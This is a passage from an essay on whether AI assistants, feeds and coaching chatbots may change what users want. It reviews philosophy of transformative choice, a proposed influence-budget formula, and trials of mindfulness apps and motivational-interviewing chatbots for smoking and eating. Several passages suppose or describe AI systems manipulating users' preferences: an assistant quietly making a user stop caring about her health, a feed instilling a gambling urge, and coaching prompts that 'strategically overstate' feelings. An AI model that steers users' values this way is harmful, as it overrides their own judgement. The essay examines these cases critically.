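Relapse aside, the smoker's later values have so far been more favourable to the change than his earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which the later values are less favourable. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it, because only his original values count. The founder of the hearing-aid company could be in a similar position if she asked to be rid of her ambition and then found her days empty.

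Parfit thought that nobody can assess a life from outside time, because every assessment is made at some moment within it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), added that people often can't know beforehand what the later moment will be like. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it and changes her core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example, and the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) lists the Buddha's transformation as a plausible historical case. Losing a craving for gadgets would hardly count as transformative, but the end of all craving, as Buddhists describe it, surely would.

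In Paul's best-known thought experiment, someone has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they tell her it is wonderful and that she can't understand until she tries. She has no way of knowing whether they are right or whether becoming a vampire just makes people like being one. The woman choosing a phone would be in much the same position if an AI system quoted happy former users to her.

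Paul and Cass Sunstein applied this problem to nudges in 2019. Sunstein and Thaler had proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". If the nudge changes a person's values, she may judge it good afterwards only because it changed them. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may have no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. A woman who has lost interest in gadgets may be content, but she might have been equally content owning many of them.

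The philosopher Richard Pettigrew looks for a better test in *Nudging for changing selves* (2023). He thinks people should decide by a weighted average of what they value now and what they value at other times. Suppose the smoker in the original example gives his later values a weight of *w* and his present values a weight of 1 − *w*. A day of the exercise is then worth 3*w* − 4(1 − *w*). With equal weights it is worth −0.5, so he should refuse. He should accept only if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew would accept a nudge if the person's overall assessment favours it both before and after, and unambiguous desirability extends his idea to a long series of nudges.

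Pettigrew's test is more flexible than theirs, since a smoker who dislikes the exercise can still decide that his later values matter more. But its result depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who chooses new weights at each step may never finish a plan, and that Paul did not find the theory convincing. If the chatbot estimated the weights, it could justify training nearly anyone by setting *w* high enough. The smoker should therefore set them himself before the exercises start.

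Some people have no settled judgement before the change. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) describes choices, such as whether to become a lawyer, in which a person has to decide how to weigh her values and what kind of person to be. It calls the freedom to decide this for oneself formative autonomy. A nudge can violate that freedom without overriding any preference, because the person has not yet formed one. The football fan who has never decided whether he wants to lose interest in betting is in this position. If a feed settled the matter for him, he would probably approve afterwards, whichever way it went.

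### Why later approval is weak evidence

A user's approval is evidence that a change was good for her only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that 95% of the people a chatbot has helped say afterwards that they are glad, and that 90% of those it has persuaded without helping say the same. If a user is equally likely to belong to either group, her saying that she is glad raises the probability that the chatbot helped her from 50% to about 51%. The better a system is at producing approval, the less its makers can learn from that approval. Nanda's endorsement of what the Buddha did to him is weak evidence for the same reason.

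Complaints are more informative than thanks. On the same figures, if a user says she regrets the change, the chance that it helped her falls to 33 per cent. Makers of a craving-reducing system should therefore give more weight to complaints from users it has changed, and look for people who have stopped using it.

Defenders of steering can answer that earlier judgements have causes too. Nicotine and years of advertising helped to form the smoker's present values, and it would be odd to treat those values as beyond question because they came first. The defenders are right that his earlier judgement isn't always the wise one. But the chatbot did not produce it, so it is a more independent check on the chatbot than his judgement after the change. For the same reason, a company whose feed had made someone want to gamble could not justify this by citing his wish to continue.

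Later approval can also carry more weight. The woman might say that she has saved £600 and sleeps better, both of which she cared about before the change, and her bank statements could confirm the savings. The makers could stop the conversations for three months and ask her again. They could also have asked her at the start what would count as a good result. It would be a bad sign if she now approved only for reasons the assistant had taught her.

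An earlier judgement may also not settle what a system should do later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. Whether she can bind herself like this is a question about commitment devices. If the assistant's makers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have avoided the conflict by easing her health worries until she no longer minded what she ate.

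### A limit on how far values may shift

If neither judgement is reliable by itself, designers could limit the amount of change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this in a paper for a January workshop that appeared online in July. They argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should set limits on how they do it. One limit, which they call bounded influence, compares the user's preferences under the system's policy, π, with her preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

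Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here E stands for the expected value, θ_t for the user's preferences at time *t*, and *d* for some measure of distance. The system must then meet two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every *t*.

*B* is a budget for the total influence up to the final time, *T*. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change.

In the smoker's case, suppose the baseline is doing nothing and the distance is the difference between his two scores for the exercise, which is 7. Training him makes his values differ from the baseline on nine of the ten days, so it uses 9 × 7 = 63 units of the budget. If *B* were 30, he could be free of his craving for four days, and then the chatbot would have to let it return. Because the distance is added again for each day a change lasts, any lasting change will eventually exhaust a fixed budget, even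 if the smoker asked for it.

The formula has two other problems. First, δ_max limits how far he can be from the baseline at any time, but he could cover that whole distance overnight. To limit speed, designers would need to cap the daily change in Δ. Second, the formula compares averages. If the chatbot were as likely to deepen his craving as to weaken it by the same amount, the average would not change and the formula would show no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares all the possible courses and their probabilities.

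The limit doesn't distinguish freeing someone from a craving from hooking them on one either, since a shift of 7 counts the same in both directions. Kanwal and Tran rely on other constraints for that. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. It would favour weakening a craving that conflicts with a smoker's concern for his health, and it would count against clips that keep a student from her work. But a system could also reduce conflict the way Alice's assistant did, by making the smoker care less about his health, and only the influence budget would restrict this. Epistemic integrity forbids making users' factual beliefs less accurate, so it would count against a secret feed whose user wrongly concludes that she has lost interest in trainers. Reflective endorsement judges the whole process by the person's values at the end, so it has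 the same weakness as final reward.

Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, which the system can only infer, and how large the limits should be. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient for addiction, where leaving someone alone may harm him. For teaching, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. The coach's makers could similarly use a good stop-smoking counsellor as the baseline and let the app change a smoker about as much as the counsellor would. That seems reasonable for a smoker who installed the app to help him quit, but less so for one who didn't, because the baseline would be a counsellor he never agreed to see.

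## Does mindfulness training by app reduce craving?

In the ten-day example, one day of exercises on a phone changed what a smoker valued, which kept the arithmetic simple. Whether software can weaken a craving at all is a factual question. If it can, people who think liberation must be one's own work also need to know how, because an app might help a smoker see something for himself or might only retrain him.

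Mindfulness apps are a good test case because their makers hope to reduce craving. In this research, mindfulness means deliberately paying attention to present experience without judging it. The apps teach it through short recordings and videos, and researchers have tested several on smokers and on people who eat more than they would like.

### How attention might weaken a craving

*Can Mindfulness Address Maladaptive Eating Behaviors?* (Brewer, Ruf and colleagues, 2018) describes craving as part of a habit loop. Stress or the sight of ice cream prompts a person to eat, she feels better for a while, and she remembers that eating helped. Each repetition strengthens the memory. Wanting a food is also different from liking it, so she may keep wanting ice cream that she no longer much enjoys.

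Dieters usually fight the loop with willpower or distraction, which don't change how rewarding they remember eating to be. Brewer and colleagues propose that people instead pay close attention to what they get from eating. One user of their eating programme ate a piece of chocolate this way and was surprised to find that one piece was enough.

The Craving to Quit app applies mindfulness training to smoking. *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior* (Taylor, Smith and Brewer, 2022) describes its craving tool. A smoker with an urge recalls how his last cigarette smelled and how his mouth, throat and lungs felt, and then rates his craving. If he still wants to smoke, he smokes attentively. If he doesn't, he rides out the urge with a short exercise in recognising, accepting, investigating and noting what he feels. Either way, he then rates how content he is. One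 patient reported that mindful smoking "smells like stinky cheese and tastes like chemicals". The tool relies on what the smoker notices rather than on health warnings.

Taylor and colleagues express the idea with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of how people and animals learn from rewards:

V(*t* + 1) = V(*t*) + α(λ(*t*) − V(*t*))

V(*t*) is the reward the smoker expects from a cigarette at his *t*-th use of the tool, and λ(*t*) is how content he feels after smoking it, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The learning rate, α, sets how far his expectation moves towards his experience. The more a cigarette disappoints him, the less he expects from the next one. A second formula gives the chance that he will smoke, where β sets how consistently he picks the option with the higher expected reward:

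P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_smoke − V_ride)))

The users in the study started with an average expected reward of 0.41 for smoking and 0.23 for riding out the urge. Their average α was 0.13 and their average β was 16.68. Suppose a smoker with these values rates two cigarettes in a row at −0.5.

| | Expected reward from smoking | Chance of smoking at the next urge |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.41 | 95% |
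| After one disappointing cigarette | 0.29 | 74% |
| After two | 0.19 | 33% |

He now expects more from riding out the urge than from smoking. Real users changed much more slowly. Each use of the tool lowered their chance of choosing to smoke by a little under one percentage point.

A second proposal is that the training weakens the link between the urge and the act. Black and Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Effect of a mindfulness training app on a cigarette quit attempt*, compare an urge to an itch. Someone who meditates through an itch without scratching becomes less likely to scratch the next one, and a smoker who sits through his urges may likewise become less likely to smoke. If so, the training could reduce smoking without weakening the urge or lowering the smoker's score on a craving questionnaire.

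The evidence for the first proposal is thin. Taylor and colleagues followed 108 people, without a control group, who had obtained the app themselves and used its craving tool at least ten times. Expected reward fell over time, and this fall statistically accounted for the drop in smoking. But the researchers had fitted their model of expected reward to the same choices about smoking, so it isn't surprising that the two moved together. Users' own ratings of contentment after smoking fell only slightly, and chance could explain the fall (p = 0.07). The number of app lessons people had completed made no difference. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have dealt with their cravings by other means.

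*Greater mindful eating practice is associated with better reversal learning* (Janssen, Duif and colleagues, 2018) compared an eight-week mindful eating course with a cooking course. People who practised mindful eating more were better at reversal learning, which means changing a choice when it stops being rewarded. This gives the first proposal a little support from outside the app studies, although people who practise a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't.

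### Trials with smokers

Much of the early optimism came from in-person training. In 2011 Judson Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 88 smokers to four weeks of mindfulness classes or to the American Lung Association's course. Seventeen weeks after the study began, 31 per cent of the mindfulness group had not smoked in the previous week, compared with 6 per cent of the other group.

The app did not match this success. In *Craving to Quit*, Garrison, Pal and colleagues (2018) gave 143 smokers the app along with questions during the day about their craving, smoking and mindfulness. Another 182 smokers got only the questions. At six months, 9.8 per cent of the app group and 12.1 per cent of the comparison group had not smoked for the past week, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their published plan for the trial, *A randomized controlled trial of smartphone-based mindfulness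 training for smoking cessation* (2015), they had named better quit rates at six months as the aim.

Craving became weaker and less frequent in both groups, and mindfulness scores rose in both, so the app's lessons alone can't explain either change. Answering daily questions about their urges may itself teach people to notice them. Or people may sign up for such trials when their cravings are at their worst, and improve regardless.

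The trial did give some support to the second proposal. Craving and smoking were less closely associated in the app group than in the comparison group, and less closely still among people who had completed more of the course. However, the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the people who completed more of the course may have been less driven by their urges to begin with. Garrison and colleagues suggest that a weaker association could help people quit in the longer term, but it had not done so by six months.

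Black and Kirkpatrick tested Headspace, a general meditation app not adapted for smokers. They assigned 213 daily smokers in California to listen to Headspace or TED talks for ten minutes twice a day in the two weeks before the smokers tried to quit. They told the TED group to listen with "full mindful attention". Everyone also received a workbook and a 20-minute counselling session, so the trial measured only what meditation added to these.

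By the fourth week of the attempt, an estimated 36 per cent of the Headspace group and 26 per cent of the TED group were going a full week without smoking, but this difference was not significant. The Headspace group had more smoke-free days over the four weeks, a result that was significant among the 174 people who had used their app at least once (p = 0.041) but not among all 213 (p = 0.052). These p-values are so close that it seems fairer to call the result borderline. The clearest benefit was among people who went on smoking, who averaged 4.95 cigarettes a day with Headspace and 5.69 with TED talks. All of these figures are based on the smokers' own reports, without breath tests. Craving was not among the outcomes, so the trial can't show whether Headspace users had weaker urges or resisted the same urges more often.

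In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) measured craving within minutes of an exercise in a microrandomised trial, which randomises moments instead of people. For two weeks, 38 smokers who were trying to quit wore a chest strap and wrist sensors. Several times a day, their phones randomly either sent a prompt or did not. One prompt compared cravings to clouds, which come and go. About half the time, the phone then asked how they felt.

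The main analysis covered the 16 people who wore the sensors and followed the prompts as intended. In the final week, their negative feelings averaged 1.98 out of 5 after a prompt and 2.07 without one. This difference was the only significant result among 27 comparisons. The prompts had no detectable effect on craving or on answers to the questions about mindfulness.

That may be partly because the prompts came at the wrong times. The sensors were meant to detect stress and smoking but almost never did, so most prompts probably reached people who were calm and not smoking. Participants did report less craving at the end of treatment than at the start, and 13 of the 38 had quit, but they were also receiving counselling and nicotine replacement.

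Reviewers disagree about whether mindfulness in general helps smokers quit. Black and Kirkpatrick cite a meta-analysis in which it helped people stay abstinent, but they also note that a later Cochrane review, Jackson, Brown and colleagues' *Mindfulness for smoking cessation* (2022), expressed little confidence in the effect. That review covered yoga and other methods as well as meditation. In some laboratory experiments, a single seven-minute meditation reduced smokers' craving when something made them anxious. This short-term effect may well be real, but it doesn't establish a lasting change in what someone wants.

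### Trials with people who overeat

The eating studies report much larger falls in craving, but they had no control groups. *Mindfulness-Based Mobile Health to Address Unhealthy Eating Among Middle-Aged Sexual Minority Women* (Sun, Nardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that gave an app called Eat Right Now to 30 overweight women who had suffered abuse or bullying when young. The app has a craving tool much like the one for smokers. After four months, the women's craving scores had fallen by 1.64 standard deviations, a very large drop, and they had lost about 4 kg on average.

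The women had joined because they often overate foods they craved, so some improvement was likely even without the app. They also knew what the app was for. Taylor and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the expected reward of overeating fell as people used a similar tool, but that study had no control group either.

In *Brief Motivational Workplace Intervention to Reduce Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Consumption*, Fornell-Villalobos, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) offered mindfulness-based recordings to hospital staff who were trying to cut down on sugary drinks. Listeners rated their craving from 1 to 10 before and after each recording. Craving fell from 4.0 to 3.1 after an introduction to managing stress and from 4.5 to 3.4 after a daily exercise on cravings, but not after the introduction to managing cravings.

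These ratings came from a randomised trial, but only from the participants who received the recordings, so there was nothing to compare them with. Thirst also fell after both introductions. Listening to a recording doesn't replace fluids, so people may have felt calmer or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### Changing desire by conditioning

Approach-avoidance training aims to change a desire without the user having to understand it. The user views pictures on her phone and always moves the phone away from herself when it shows crisps, for example, and towards herself when it shows apples. She may then come to want crisps less.

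Aulbach, Roettger and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a smartphone-delivered Approach-Avoidance intervention in dietary behavior*, tried this with 156 people who wanted to change what they ate. The pictures showed foods that each person wanted to eat more or less often. The training consisted of six sessions of about five minutes each over two weeks. A placebo group did the same task but pushed and pulled every food equally often.

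In the days after training, people's cravings for the foods they wanted to eat less of had weakened by 6.3 points more, on a 100-point scale, than in the placebo group. But the cravings came just as often, and people ate as much as before. Four weeks later, the difference in strength had gone. The training also did not increase people's desire for the foods they were trying to eat more of.

This effect is small, but it is better evidence that software can lower craving than any of the mindfulness trials provide. People who meditate know they are meditating, which may influence how they rate their cravings. In this trial, neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real training, and both groups expected about equal benefit. The best-controlled fall in craving therefore came from an exercise that didn't ask participants to examine their cravings. A drop of a few points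 that disappears within a month doesn't seriously challenge the view that only insight can end craving, but these trials are not evidence that awareness works better than conditioning.

Aulbach and colleagues suggest that people with weaker cravings may have put less effort into resisting them, and so eaten the same amount. If they are right, a coach might lower a smoker's craving score without reducing how much he smokes, so its makers would have to measure both.

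An app using this training would also have to take care to follow the request rule. The participants wanted to eat less of the targeted foods, but people doing such training usually don't know that it pairs certain foods with certain movements. An app could tell them before they start. Aulbach and colleagues examined whether noticing the pairing changed the training's effect, but couldn't reach a conclusion.

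### Dropout, harm and money

Most of these results describe people who kept going with the training. Ten of the 30 women in the eating study dropped out within four months. In the Headspace trial, about a quarter of the smokers did not complete the final assessment, although the researchers paid $2.50 for each session, which ordinary users don't get. The hospital coaches encouraged people to use the recordings at least once a week. They counselled 247 people, and the recordings were used 121 times in a year. An app that works only for people who persist may still be worth having, but its makers should not expect the average user to do as well as those who finish.

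Meditation can also do harm. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, a plan for a study of people who meditate regularly, cites estimates that 31 to 58 per cent of meditators have intense or unpleasant experiences and that about 9 per cent have trouble functioning as a result. These estimates come from surveys of meditators in general, who may misremember, not from trials of craving apps. But some evidence suggests that harm is more common after people finish their first instruction and have little support from a teacher, and many app users never have a teacher.

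Studies of other apps suggest what the milder problems might be. In *Design Preferences, Routines, and Well-Being of Older Adults Using Voice-Guided Digital Mindfulness*, a 74-year-old woman got back pain from sitting still, and a 66-year-old man complained that the recording reminded him of things he regretted just when he was feeling calm. In *USleep*, a trial of bedtime recordings, 12 people reported negative effects, including relying on the app to fall asleep when it wasn't necessary. The makers of a craving app should check for the same dependence.

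None of the women using Eat Right Now reported an adverse effect, but 30 people are too few to reveal a rare one. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* recommends that apps ask users about bad experiences and warn beginners that they may have some. In the United States, most meditation apps count as wellness products, so their makers decide whether to ask.

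Brewer's financial interest is another reason for caution. He founded the company that developed Craving to Quit and Eat Right Now, which the health company Sharecare later bought. He is also an author of the 2011 trial, the six-month trial of the app, the study of the reward model and the eating study. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and he and his colleagues did publish the result that went against the app. But much of the evidence for the reward-value mechanism comes from people close to the product, so a trial by researchers with no stake in it would be more useful than another by the same team. In the Headspace trial, a statistician outside the research team ran the tests, and the investigators did not know who had been in which group until the main tests were complete.

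### Awareness and insight

None of these researchers measured insight in the Buddhist sense. The closest they came was using mindfulness questionnaires, with questions such as whether people do things without paying attention. But a smoker can pay close attention and still lack this insight, because he still believes that the next thing he wants will satisfy him.

Brewer and colleagues rightly see an overlap between the ancient and modern accounts of craving. In both, people want things partly because they misjudge what those things will give them. But a smoker who discovers that cigarettes taste of chemicals has learned something about cigarettes, while the Dhammapada's claim concerns everything conditioned, including chocolate, promotions and the pleasant feeling of having ridden out an urge. In the reward model, the smoker quits because he has come to expect more from something else. Nanda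 lost interest in the young woman for the same reason when he saw the nymphs, before he had any insight.

Researchers could test for something closer to insight. If a smoker has understood craving in general, his other cravings should weaken, including some the app didn't cover, and they should stay weaker after he deletes it. A trial could ask him about food, shopping and how much he minds what people think of him. This still wouldn't measure *taṇhā*, but a smoker who merely disliked cigarettes would be unlikely to show these changes.

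Researchers could test whether awareness itself reduces craving by comparing the craving tool with a version that distracts the smoker until the urge passes. Taylor and colleagues call for this kind of comparison. If both versions worked equally well, the coach's makers could offer whichever the smoker preferred, but could no longer claim that he had freed himself through awareness.

Even a strong result would apply mainly to the coach, not to the assistant or the feed, because the people in these trials wanted to smoke less or eat differently and did the exercises themselves.

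## Can a chatbot change desires by motivational interviewing?

Smokers who install a mindfulness app usually already want to quit. But more than half of all smokers are ambivalent, according to Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*. They know that smoking is bad for them, but they like it and don't think about it much. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style for ambivalent people, in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The psychologist William Miller began developing it in the early 1980s and later wrote its standard textbook with Stephen Rollnick.

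A chatbot that used motivational interviewing well might change what a smoker wants and still leave the choice to him. Critics doubt he would have as much choice as it seems, because the chatbot would decide which of his reasons to dwell on.

### How the method works

Miller and Rollnick ask counsellors to bring four dispositions to the conversation, as Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, explain:

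- *Partnership*: the counsellor treats the client as an expert on his own life.
- *Acceptance*: she recognises his worth, tries to see things as he does, affirms his strengths and respects his right to decide.
- *Compassion*: she pursues his welfare and not her own.
- *Evocation*: she draws out motives he already has, instead of supplying new ones.

A counsellor practises motivational interviewing through open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. A reflection states what the client seems to mean, and a complex reflection adds something the client has only implied. The counsellor also asks permission before giving information or advice. The University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a handout for practitioners, warns against telling people why they should work towards a goal.

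Throughout, she listens for *change talk*, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, and *sustain talk*, which is anything he says in favour of carrying on as he is. She encourages change talk and responds to sustain talk with empathy, without arguing.

Suppose a smoker tells his quit-smoking app that he is no longer sure he wants to quit. The app asks, "What do you like about smoking, and what don't you like?" This is an open question, since he can't answer it with a yes or no. He says that a cigarette is the only thing that calms him down at work, which is sustain talk, and that his daughter has started hiding his lighter, which is change talk. The app replies, "She's worried about you, and that bothers you." This is a complex reflection, because he hasn't said that he is bothered. He agrees, and mentions that he once stopped for three weeks. The app offers an affirmation: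 "Three weeks takes determination." It then asks permission to give him information: "Would you like to hear what other people do about stress at work?" He says yes, and it tells him about nicotine gum and short walks. It ends with a summary: "Your daughter is worried, you've stopped before, and you'd like another way to calm down at work. It's up to you. What do you think you'll do?"

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* connects the method with self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they want partly by hearing what they say. A smoker who hears himself give reasons for quitting may conclude that he wants to quit. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which clients whose speech contained a greater proportion of change talk later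 reduced their risky behaviour more. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because people who are already close to quitting probably talk more about quitting.

Motivational interviewing by human counsellors works better than no treatment for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use, according to a review cited in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026). The effects tend to be weaker for smoking than for drinking, but most of the chatbot research has been about smoking.

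### Gentle and confrontational chatbots

He, Basar and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of the motivational interviewing style in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 229 smokers to one of two chatbots, both called Roby, for two sessions of five to ten minutes. One used motivational interviewing. The other used confrontational counselling, which meant giving unrequested facts about the dangers of smoking, challenging excuses and telling people how to quit. Humans had written the replies for both.

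Smokers who talked to the version of Roby that used motivational interviewing rated its empathy at 3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.94 for the confrontational version, and were more satisfied with the conversation. But their intention to quit was not significantly higher than the other group's. On a scale from 0 to 10, it started at about 5.3 in both groups and ended at 6.26 with motivational interviewing and 5.91 with confrontation. In an exploratory analysis, intention rose more between the two sessions in the motivational interviewing group, which is a reason to run a longer trial.

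The two chatbots may have been too similar for the comparison to reveal much. One woman who got the confrontational Roby had been dreading a lecture and was surprised not to receive one. The participants were light smokers, averaging 21 years old and five cigarettes a day. No group went without a chatbot, so the small rise in both groups could have come from the conversations or just from taking part in a study about quitting.

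### A counsellor that writes its own replies

Ali and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build MIBot, a chatbot that generates all of its own replies. Clinicians helped refine its instructions over many rounds of practice conversations to address problems such as talking too much and starting to plan before a smoker was ready.

The researchers paid 106 smokers to talk to MIBot, for 19 minutes on average. Before the conversation and a week later, the smokers rated from 0 to 10 how important quitting was to them, how confident they were that they would succeed, and how ready they were to quit.

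| Rating | Before | One week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

(Rounding explains why the change in importance is not exactly the difference between the two averages.)

The main result is the rise in confidence, and confidence predicts successful quitting. But the study had no control group, and the researchers had chosen people mainly because their confidence was low. People with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time even without an intervention. Confidence also differs from desire, since a smoker can become surer that he could quit but want to quit no more than before. The rating closest to a desire is importance, which rose by half a point.

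By an automated count, 98 per cent of MIBot's remarks were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92 per cent in a set of good human demonstrations. GPT-4o also did this counting, though its labels agreed fairly well with those of four human annotators. But the smokers gave MIBot 42 out of 50 for empathy, while nurses in another study averaged 46.

An earlier experiment in the same project casts doubt on how much the counselling skills matter. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, describe four versions of MIBot that asked people what they liked and disliked about smoking, what they would like to change, what life would then look like and what step they could take. Three versions reflected on each answer, and the fourth just said "thank you". A week later,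 confidence had risen with all four, with no significant differences between them. One of the reflecting versions also raised importance and readiness, which the "thank you" version did not, so reflections may add something. But much of the benefit could come from spending a few minutes on good questions. These questions aren't neutral, because asking people what they would like to change about their smoking assumes that they would like to change something.

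Users' opinions of a chatbot also depend on which others they have encountered. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, compared 143 people who used one version of MIBot two weeks before ChatGPT came out with 129 who used the same version six months afterwards. The later group was less satisfied and found it less empathetic. But within that group, people who knew ChatGPT well wrote longer answers, and the importance they gave to quitting rose more (a correlation of 0.30). They may have been more used to confiding in a chatbot, or they may have differed in some other way, since the study didn't assign people to use ChatGPT. A company can't assume that the chatbot users like best will change them most.

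### Trials that counted who quit

QuitBot is a 42-day programme of short daily conversations with a persona called Ellen. It focuses on bonding with the user and follows US guidelines for stopping smoking, so a trial of it doesn't test motivational interviewing alone. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) compared QuitBot with a US government text-message programme and with a group that had to wait three months for QuitBot. After three months, 31 per cent of the QuitBot group said they hadn't smoked for 30 days, against 35 per cent of the text-message group and 7 per cent of those waiting.

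Bricker and colleagues emphasise another comparison, between people who finished their programmes. Of these, 63 per cent of QuitBot users had stopped smoking, compared with 38.5 per cent of text-message users. But about a third of QuitBot users finished, while about four-fifths of text-message users did, and they could finish without replying to any texts. People who hold 42 conversations about quitting are probably more determined than people who only receive messages, so it is fairer to compare all participants. On that comparison, QuitBot was much better than waiting and no better than texts. The researchers ran the trial in 2018 and 2019, before adding a language model to answer users' questions.

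Pooled results are more encouraging. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 58,796 participants, in which people offered a conversational program were 29 per cent more likely to be abstinent after six months. If 10 in 100 smokers would be abstinent without the program, about 13 would be with it. These programs included group-chat bots and avatars that taught a different therapy, so the result is stronger evidence for chatbots in general than for motivational interviewing.

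The evidence on craving is weaker. *Chatting your way to quitting* reports that smokers' cravings fell while they used a chatbot, but the study didn't compare them with smokers who didn't use one. In the six-month trial of Craving to Quit, the comparison group's cravings fell too. The 2026 research has mostly tested chatbots' skill or what users think of them. Borsari and colleagues gave 39 smokers a motivational interviewing chatbot called TAMI and interviewed nine of them, who liked its anonymity and reminders but complained that it misunderstood them. In the design stage, smokers had asked for a chatbot that would check on their motivation without being too "pushy".

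Talking with a chatbot can probably help some people stop smoking. Researchers still know little about whether it changes what people want, or whether motivational interviewing does this better than other kinds of conversation.

### The charge of disguised steering

Miller himself raised the ethical problem in *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention* (1994). He observed that the question of motivating someone usually comes up when a therapist sees a problem and the client doesn't, so the therapist already has a direction in mind before the client has asked for anything.

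The coach's summary to the ambivalent smoker shows how that direction can enter. He had said that a cigarette was the only thing that calmed him down at work, which is a reason to go on smoking. The summary turned this into a wish for another way to calm down, which he had never expressed. The coach told no lies and reminded him that the decision was his, but he made it just after hearing a summary that repeated his reasons for quitting and left out his best reason for smoking.

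Black and Forsberg think that motivational interviewing can amount to manipulation. They quote an earlier argument by Black and the psychologist Ásgeir Helgason that encouraging clients to argue for one outcome may distort their decision by playing down good reasons against it. The worry is greater if self-perception theory is right, because a counsellor who influences what clients say also influences what they conclude about themselves.

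Engineers have written this selectivity into their systems. *MIThinker* (2026) rates AI counsellors on two five-point scales, with top scores for a marked and consistent effort to strengthen a client's change talk and weaken their sustain talk. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) gives its AI coach instructions that recommend selective summaries to reinforce change talk and say that a reflection "might strategically overstate or understate" a feeling. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) describes CounselLLM, a chatbot for people who are undecided about their diet. The human counsellors in the study mostly asked clients to picture themselves without their unhealthy habits. CounselLLM also asked clients how they saw themselves with those habits, which the researchers say arouses distress and urgency and helps people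 internalise the need for change.

Miller and Rollnick hold that motivational interviewing works only if the change fits the client's own goals or values. The smoker, for example, already cared about his daughter before he spoke to the coach. If so, the method corrects someone by his own standards, which is the easiest kind of paternalism to defend.

Black and Forsberg find the claim implausible. A counsellor can reinforce any remark in favour of change, including one that has little to do with what the client values most. Even if the claim were true, it would justify too much, because nearly everyone has some value that a salesman could appeal to. A bookmaker, for example, could draw out a customer's love of excitement without departing from the customer's own values.

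I expect the answer to depend on the client. Someone with a strong, settled view will notice when a counsellor keeps returning to the other side, and can say so. But the method is meant for people without a settled view, whose decision could depend on what the counsellor emphasises. Researchers could measure the effect of this emphasis by randomly assigning ambivalent smokers to a chatbot that reflects only change talk or to one that reflects both sides equally. The "thank you" experiment suggests that the difference might be small.

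Black and Forsberg think some risk of manipulation is acceptable when the benefits are large, as when motivational interviewing helps people with HIV to keep taking their medication. The method may still be better than lecturing people or leaving them alone. They want counsellors to admit the risk and argue openly about when it is worth taking.

### When a counsellor should stay neutral

Miller and Rollnick have also set limits on the method, one of which concerns neutrality. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller says a counsellor must consciously choose whether to move a client towards a particular change or to stay neutral, which he calls equipoise. A standard example is someone deciding whether to give a kidney to a relative. The counsellor should not influence that decision, so she explores the reasons on each side with equal care, a procedure called decisional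 balance. Staying neutral takes skill, because she has to notice which side she has been encouraging. A 2010 conference session asked whether neutral motivational interviewing was an oxymoron or a new frontier, and Miller answered "Yes" in *Comments on “MI in Equipoise”* (2012), apparently meaning that it was both.

The other limit concerns the counsellor's own interest. Miller and Rollnick say it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product, to fill beds in a private clinic or to get someone's consent to take part in research. Their definition of compassion rules out using the method to pursue one's own interests.

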